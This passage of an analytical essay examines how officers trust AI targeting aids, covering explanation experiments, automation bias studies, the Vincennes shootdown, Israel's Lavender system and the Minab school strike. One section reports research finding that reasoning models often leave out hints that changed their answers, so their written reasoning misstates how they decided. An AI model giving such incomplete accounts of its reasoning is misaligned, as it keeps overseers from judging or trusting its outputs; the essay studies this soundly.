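Here $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the screen highlights the regions with the largest $w_i$. If the launch tube is highlighted, the model has at least used a relevant part of the picture. If the trees are highlighted, it may have learned to associate launchers with forests. Highlights can therefore expose a bad reason for an answer, but they are less useful for confirming a good one, because a crane's arm may be highlighted for the same reason as a launch tube.

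Software can also show the officer the training pictures most similar to the new one. It finds them by turning each picture into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. If the five closest pictures all show launchers in a desert, and the drone is flying over snow, the officer learns that the training data may include few launchers in snow. But if the labellers made a consistent mistake, the examples will repeat it and seem to confirm the system's answer.

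Language models produce written reasoning, which is the easiest of these aids to read but the hardest to compare with what the model computed.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation helps people catch errors only if it leads them to reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting just as many more of the right ones. Most experiments have not found that explanations do this.

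Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind the answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time.

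Explanations of the AI's answer tended to improve people's accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to reduce accuracy on the beer reviews and law questions but raised it by 5% on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help. Explanations written by a human expert did not produce significantly better results, so the low quality of the AI's explanations was probably not the main problem.

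The confidence scores were quite good at showing people where to look. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence. Someone who carefully checked only those answers could have caught seven of the mistakes, but would have missed the eighth, which had a high score.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained the replacements it suggested. Some participants also had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click to ask for it. The results from 199 people show how often they picked the right ingredient to remove:

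| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a step to encourage thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The AI helped on average, but people who used it did far worse on the questions it got wrong. The extra step prevented some of these errors. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that the step also lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. The experiment didn't test the AI's suggestions without explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations alone caused the fall from 49% to 8%.

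In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI made mistakes by overlooking an ingredient in a picture. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could have found the mistake. The list nevertheless helped little. People might have made this comparison more often if they had known that the AI failed in this way, but this was not tested.

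In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, in fields that included medicine, finance and defence. They concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Complex explanations can overload people, while very simple ones can be especially misleading when the AI is wrong. Romeo and Conti are more hopeful about getting people to check the AI's answers. In one hiring study they reviewed, people who knew that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. This supports teaching users about a system's failures, although the study had only 93 participants.

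Experiments with newer AI have had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, 320 people predicted a person's income or whether a student would pass. Explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o made people follow its predictions more often, whether right or wrong, but did not make them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate. They could probably have scored about 76% by copying the AI every time.

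*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Performance improved because people accepted more good advice, which is a benefit if the system is usually right. But the explanations did not help people catch errors, and catching errors is the main reason for having an officer review a target.

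*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that get users to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Explanations of single answers belong to the second group, but a person can read 20 good ones without learning, for example, that the system fails in snow. In these experiments, such explanations seem to have been a poor way to teach users how reliable the system was.

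Explanations do sometimes help people catch an AI's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which explanations of causes helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Romeo and Conti discuss an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, in which explanations reduced overreliance under specific conditions, when they were easy to use and the task was hard. This is probably because checking an answer with such explanations takes less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For a targeting officer, a link to the original photograph with its date might make checking easier in this way, but a paragraph about why a building looks military might not.

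Most of these experiments tested members of the public on short tasks with little at stake. Trained officers might use explanations better, but they might also have less time to read them, since the Patriot crew had a minute for the whole decision.

### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

A language model's explanation can be persuasive without describing what produced the answer. The model writes one token at a time, so its written reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes before the answer.

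In one prompt, Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to give its decision first and then explain it persuasively. In others, they asked for neutral or extremely persuasive explanations. GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three styles in 56 of 58 income cases and 55 of 58 student cases. Because the style of explanation hardly affected the predictions, a reader could not judge a prediction by how convincing its explanation sounded.

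The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may have different rates. But an intelligence file could easily contain a similar hint, such as a note that headquarters expects to find a launcher on a certain road. The model might follow the note, then write a sensible explanation that mentions only wheels and tubes.

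A model's written reasoning is still useful when it contains claims that someone can check. If a model writes that report 14 places a missile unit on the road, an officer can open report 14 to see whether it does. This tests the evidence for the answer, even if the model reached the answer in some other way.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Some researchers think a system's record matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even elite pilots can, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Commanders also rely on scouts whose brains they can't inspect and on satellite receivers that few of them could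 explain. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that people with good judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they have minimal knowledge of what the systems do.

The comparison with instruments works when conditions repeat and failures are obvious. One catapult launch is much like another, and everyone on deck can see when one goes wrong, so the navy can learn how often the computer fails. Target recognition in a new war has neither advantage, because the enemy adapts and many mistakes are never discovered.

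The comparison with scouts is less convincing. A scout can admit that he saw the vehicle for only two seconds, and his commander can ask what else it might have been. A language model can answer the same question, but its answer may have little to do with what produced the original label. Scouts also tend to make different mistakes from one another, while 50 units using the same classifier may all mistake the same kind of crane for a launcher.

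Reliability is nonetheless a good reason to leave some decisions to a machine. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who trusted the system too little could be overwhelmed. He objects to using the same mode in skies full of friendly aircraft. To tell these situations apart, a commander has to know which conditions the tests covered, so relying on a system's test results also requires understanding when it fails.

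People won't necessarily act on that understanding. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make even obvious errors. But an army can teach that understanding in advance, and explanations can help produce it if developers and testers use them before the system reaches the field. If highlights show that a classifier often relies on trees, testers can try it on launchers in open ground, measure how many it misses and warn officers about those misses. An officer with one minute to decide can use that warning more easily than a new set of highlights for every target.

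## When do people trust the machine too much or too little?

An officer who knows when a system tends to fail still has to decide, case by case, whether to follow it. Following it too readily is called automation bias, and rejecting it too readily is called algorithm aversion. To distinguish these errors from sensible choices, researchers need to know how reliable the machine was, how reliable the person was and how serious each mistake would have been. The two main military experiments leave some of this out, so their main results are weaker evidence about trust than they appear.

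### How much trust is warranted

Suppose an officer and a program each decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. The officer is right with probability $h$ and the program with probability $m$. If both kinds of aircraft are equally common and the two make independent errors, then when they disagree, the chance that the program is right is

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h)+h(1-m)}.$$

If the officer is right 80% of the time and the program 90%, the program will be right in 69% of their disagreements. If the program is right only 60% of the time, that falls to 27%. An officer who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore side with whichever of them is more accurate in the kind of case at hand. A program that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time in snow.

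The right decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose the program labels an aircraft hostile, the officer thinks it is friendly, and the chance that the program is right is 69%. A commander who strikes only when that chance is above 90% should hold fire, even though she believes the program is probably right. If the aircraft turns out to be hostile, an experimenter who simply counts rejections of correct advice would record her decision as algorithm aversion. But she held fire because the chance was below her threshold, not because she distrusted the program.

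### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Errors of omission are much harder to catch than errors of commission, because nothing on the screen shows analysts where to look. In the earlier drone fleet example, the classifier flagged 9 of the 10 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Analysts can review the 109 flagged vehicles to avoid bombing a truck, but to find the launcher that the classifier missed, they would have to review the other 9,891.

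Armies may also learn less from failures to act. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An army may therefore investigate a missed launcher less thoroughly than a wrongful strike, even if it finds out about the miss.

Errors of commission become harder to catch as the machine improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is right 90% of the time, an officer has to check ten recommendations on average to find a mistake. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the officer has to check a thousand, and after approving 500 correct ones will see little reason to look closely at the next. Military Times'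 *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that operators' skills fade until they can no longer supervise the system properly.

It can be reasonable to check a machine less often when it makes fewer mistakes. A check is worth making only if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the time and effort it takes, and that harm shrinks as mistakes become rarer. Checking less than this standard requires is a bias. When a mistake could destroy a building full of people, even a very small chance of one can justify several minutes of checking.

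Less careful checking can also cancel most of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 80 of those mistakes, so 20 get through. Its replacement is wrong in only 20 of every 1,000, but the reviewers have become less careful and catch only 2, so 18 get through. A planner who assumed that reviewers would still catch 80% of mistakes would have expected only 4 to get through.

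Seeing a machine fail can also make people trust it too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people distrusted a system more after it had failed, even if it was normally very reliable. If a program has been right 200 times and then makes one mistake, it has still been right 99.5% of the time, and an officer who stops using it has overreacted. But if the mistake came on the first snowy day, he has good reason to distrust the program in snow and keep using it in clear weather.

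### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know who relies on AI most, so they surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United States, Britain, France, Sweden and Russia. Each person had to decide from a picture whether a military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

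Ten timed rounds followed. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. After they answered, a teammate usually offered an opinion, and they could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters varied three things at random:

- whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training
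- whether its advice was right or wrong

In one of the nine resulting conditions, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI on their knowledge of it, their familiarity with it and whether they had used it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching their answer after receiving the AI's input. The chance rose to 25% for people with roughly average scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. It rose more steeply with familiarity alone, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, going from 19% to 29% before falling to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

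The curve shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the AI well. Stronger evidence comes from people who scored below 60% during practice. Of the switches that Horowitz and Kahn could classify as helpful or harmful, about half were helpful among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad.

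The right-hand end of the curve is uncertain because few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The task was also hard for most people. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. A participant who could only guess would lose nothing by following a teammate who might do better.

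People who did well in practice relied on the AI less. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18% of the time after its advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. The best scorers switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16% when it was described as still in training, while the worst scorers switched at about the same rate for both. Participants overall followed a fully trained human analyst more often than a fully tested AI, but preferred an AI still in training to a human trainee.

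### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results cover only the five easier rounds, because an important feature could be completely hidden in the harder rounds, so nobody could check the advice by looking at the picture.

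| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from the AI | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

News reports and the study itself emphasise that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0%. Those rounds include the ones in which the AI was right. It was wrong about half the time, so the rates roughly double when only the rounds with wrong advice are counted. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model that allows for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it. Their margins of error run from about 4 to 12% for cadets and from 15 to 21% for civilians. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often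 as the civilians.

The figures in the last row are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call them rates of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals don't fit this. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice. They count 516, which is far too many if they left out the rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

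The 44 to 45% therefore seems to include people who kept a first answer that was already right. A participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score about 50% for algorithm aversion, and so would one who ignored all advice. The figures can't distinguish these two cases, and they don't show that aversion was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

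Their counts allow a rough but more useful comparison. If exactly half the advice was right, the cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, while the civilians did so about 78 and 143 times. So the AI's advice may have helped the cadets slightly more often than it hurt them, and hurt the civilians nearly twice as often as it helped them. Being helped more often than hurt would be a better sign of well-calibrated trust than the low rate of automation bias, which a person can achieve by ignoring the AI completely.

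### Why did the cadets do better?

Skill is one possible explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, which is close to guessing. When advice is right only half the time, the formula for disagreements reduces to $1-h$. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should therefore expect the AI to be right in only 23% of their disagreements, compared with 48% for a civilian. This gave the cadets good reason to keep their answers, while switching would have made little difference to the civilians' accuracy. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

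Knowledge of AI is another possible explanation. About 14% of the cadets answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original 9,000 people. More cadets also disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while among the civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. But background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the statistical model controlled for the other factors. This isn't conclusive, because the model tested only for a straight-line effect and could have missed a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

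The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to what they knew about the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in training. The civilians switched almost equally often in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. A summary table in the same study gives overall switching rates about twice as high, without explanation, so the difference between the groups is more dependable than the rates themselves. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. The automation bias reported in the experiment may therefore be mostly a willingness to take advice from any adviser, human or machine.

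The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence. Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians; they did not train one group and leave another untrained. The cadets also differed from the civilians in sex ratio, career choice and nationality, since the civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues write that they can't prove that training made the difference.

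The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology, but familiarity with chatbots could still have changed how people respond to the word "AI". Cadets are also not serving officers, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

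There was no real danger either, and a cadet who misidentified an aircraft lost nothing. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants did not learn during the timed rounds whether the AI had been right, so they couldn't come to rely on it over months of good performance or lose faith in it after a failure. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. The results therefore apply to capable newcomers in their first minutes with an unfamiliar system, and the experiment did not test officers who have seen 500 correct recommendations in a row.

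### What officers say they would trust

In October 2023 Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for the highest ranks, about their trust in AI. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy, but they did not have to act on their answers. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario, which differed in features such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko combined these features at random, a method called a conjoint experiment, to estimate the effect of each one separately.

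Lushenko converted their answers to a scale from 0, for strong distrust, to 1, for strong trust. These were some of the effects:

| Change in the scenario | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
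| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |

The officers trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control with a person, so they did not want as much human control as possible. It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia had it too.

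Civilian deaths had almost three times the effect of precision. This is hard to describe as trust in the ordinary sense, because an officer can be sure that a system will work as promised and still not want to use it. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the answers probably also reflect moral approval. Similarly, the superiors of the commander who holds fire at 69% might conclude that she needs more confidence in the software when she actually disagrees with them about acceptable risk.

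The average ratings were mostly around 0.65, slightly on the side of trust. Lushenko (2024) had nonetheless concluded in an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, that service members overall question the merits of working with AI. One officer's trust depended on performance, with precision above 95% wanted for strike systems that have no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". Anyone who acted on the second view would reject some advice that was more likely to be right than their own judgment.

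These answers are weak evidence about what the same officers would do at a targeting screen. The survey gave officers the technology's precision and the number of civilians it would kill, but an officer reviewing a recommendation has to estimate both. Lushenko interprets the results as being about strategic decisions, although the scenarios describe a technology the army uses in battle. He also notes that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Officers who say they want human oversight may still approve recommendations quickly when hundreds are waiting.

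Trust also affects how people respond to an opponent's machines. Horowitz and the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran survey experiments on American national security practitioners. The Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making* reports that these practitioners made significantly different decisions in crises when either their own side or a rival was using AI. The summary doesn't give the direction or size of the effect. It could go either way. If a rival's drone crosses a border, a minister who blames faulty software might let the matter pass, while one who thinks the software is reliable might see a deliberate provocation.

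### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system linked its radar, computers and weapons. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

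The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only part of this account. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but Aegis did not label it an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to judge that themselves. The data also didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same kind of code and followed commercial routes.

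The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew gave the airliner the standard label for an unknown aircraft from there, "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, an operator's identification equipment briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the ship's large screens.

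The code had probably come from a different aircraft. The operator's equipment picked up replies from a particular area, which he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. It was probably still set to Bandar Abbas, from which unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computer, which matched each code to a radar track automatically, never recorded a military code for the airliner. So the mistake began when someone trusted a machine's reading too readily, although better information was available in another part of the same system.

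The crew then misread the altitude. As the aircraft approached, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, and three others on watch also believed this. His console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed on the reports without looking at his own console, which would also have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

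Two medical specialists who examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation: people who are convinced that they are under attack may miss or misperceive data that contradict this. Algorithm aversion is a poor description of what the petty officer did, because there is no sign that he looked at a correct altitude and decided that the computer was wrong. His beliefs about the aircraft seem to have distorted what he saw or remembered.

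A change of track number may also have confused the crew. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474 and later changed it to 4131. The recorded data show that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. By then the number belonged to another aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 knots, but it was about 380. The similarity between 445 and 448 may be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain the altitude, which the investigators could not account for either.

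Captain Will Rogers first heard of the threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. The large screens in front of him could not show changes in altitude. When an officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. But the investigators found that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing, and several of the warnings went out on a military frequency.

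The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one fact would have settled the matter, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked within the next nine miles. The best evidence for calling the case one of too little trust comes from Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation. He concluded only that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the information from the ship's computers.

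Rogers's decision also depended on how he weighed the risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft against the risk of letting a hostile one attack. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the navy had since told commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. A captain who expects an attack to kill many of his crew may fire even when the probability that an aircraft is hostile is fairly low. If he also first assumes that an unknown aircraft is hostile, he needs evidence that it is harmless before he will hold fire. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that the proof never came. Better use of the computers would have lowered the estimated probability that the aircraft was an F-14, but Rogers would still have had to judge how low it had to be for him to hold fire.

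The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft at about 11,000 feet and judged that it was no threat. He considered its course, the lack of radar signals, earlier flights and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of his crew had recognised it as a commercial flight. But the aircraft wasn't heading for the Sides, and he wasn't in a gun battle, so he may have judged better partly because he had less to fear.

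The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 believed their system's wrong label, while the Vincennes crew mislabelled an aircraft themselves after a stray reading and then overlooked correct data. Telling both crews to trust their systems more, or less, would have helped one and harmed the other. In a 2024 report comparing the two systems, Kahn and colleagues warn that accidents remain possible even when an organisation manages automation bias well, especially when people are under stress. Crowe suggested that the navy look into showing on Aegis's large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

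## How have AI-assisted decisions gone wrong in recent wars?

Investigators could reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown almost second by second, because the ship recorded its data and the Pentagon published its findings. Nothing comparable is public for the recent failures that involved AI. Israel has not released the records of its Lavender system, the Pentagon is withholding its inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab, and the story of a chatbot and a Chinese ship comes from four anonymous sources. In each case it is fairly clear where the process broke down, but people disagree about how much the software was to blame.

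### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is a system that Israeli intelligence used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Most of what is known about it comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, who interviewed six intelligence officers. They said the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% had been marked correctly. The army then approved the list for general use.

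One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name. The main check was that the target was a man, since a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check could not catch most of the errors the officers described. The system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

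If a tenth of the 37,000 were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. The number killed by mistake could be different, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. The error rate also depends on the checkers' own definition of a militant, which may have been too broad. A system can produce such a list and still be very accurate by one measure. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so with 3,700 false matches, Lavender would have been right about more than 99.8% of those who were not militants.

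The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about words, since a database that combines evidence about people can also be used to score them. But the army and the officers also disagree about how much checking took place. Busy officers may not have carried out the required examinations, and no outside body has audited the records.

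Elizabeth Dwoskin's later account for the Washington Post, *Israel built an "AI factory" for war* (2024), also describes Lavender as producing a percentage score, but focuses more on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. A former legal adviser to the army told her that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian death for a senior militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the ratio in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for one low-ranking militant. Officers who spoke to Abraham had given a similar figure of 15 to 20. The army told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate.

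A limit of 15 bystander deaths per strike can matter far more than a 10% error rate in identifying targets. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, 10 of them on the wrong man, and each kills 15 bystanders, for a total of 1,510 civilian deaths. A perfect classifier would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and 160 of the deaths. If commanders kept the flawed classifier but allowed only one bystander death per strike, there would be at most 110 civilian deaths. Actual strikes may kill more or fewer people than the limit, so this is not an estimate for Gaza, but it shows why better software would have done little for most of the people at risk.

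Commanders also controlled the length of the list. One of Abraham's sources said the number of targets kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the bar adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the 90% accuracy found in one sample may not have applied after the bar moved.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but there is little doubt that it fired them. Within two weeks, a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that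 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in June that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose.

The death tolls differ. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), 73 of the pupils in his count were boys, though many reports describe a girls' school. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media have reported 168 dead in one version and 168 children plus 14 adults in another. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)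 says there has been no final accounting.

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More walls in 2022 separated what is now a medical clinic from the other buildings. The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, summarised in Torpey's (2026) *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Bloomberg found that by 2018 an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

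In 2019, one American analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report described in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The people who planned the strike never saw the note. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. So the Minab entry was probably one of many that nobody had corrected.

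The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. This would date it to about 2019, after the entrances, play area and painted walls had appeared. If that is right, old imagery can't be the whole explanation, because even those pictures could have shown a school. The pictures may have been too blurred or taken from a poor angle, or the reviewers may have expected a naval base and checked only that the buildings were still standing.

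### Did Maven contribute?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the first detailed account, largely cleared the software of blame. The Semafor article, published in March, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on a list Central Command had compiled over decades. They also said that people had overlooked changes in satellite pictures and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

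Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake. An internet search, or software that compares new images with old ones pixel by pixel, might have caught it. Reviewers normally looked over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could send anything odd for such a comparison. But a reviewer who saw only the old record had little reason to request a comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did.

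Six months later, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon inquiry gave Bloomberg a less favourable account. According to Torpey, they agreed that the intelligence and images were out of date, but added that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, but the officials could not explain why.

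The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Semafor's sources explain how the false record arose and why it survived, years before Maven recommended anything. Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody caught it at the end. If both are right, the software did not introduce the error, but a false belief about the software helped the error go unnoticed.

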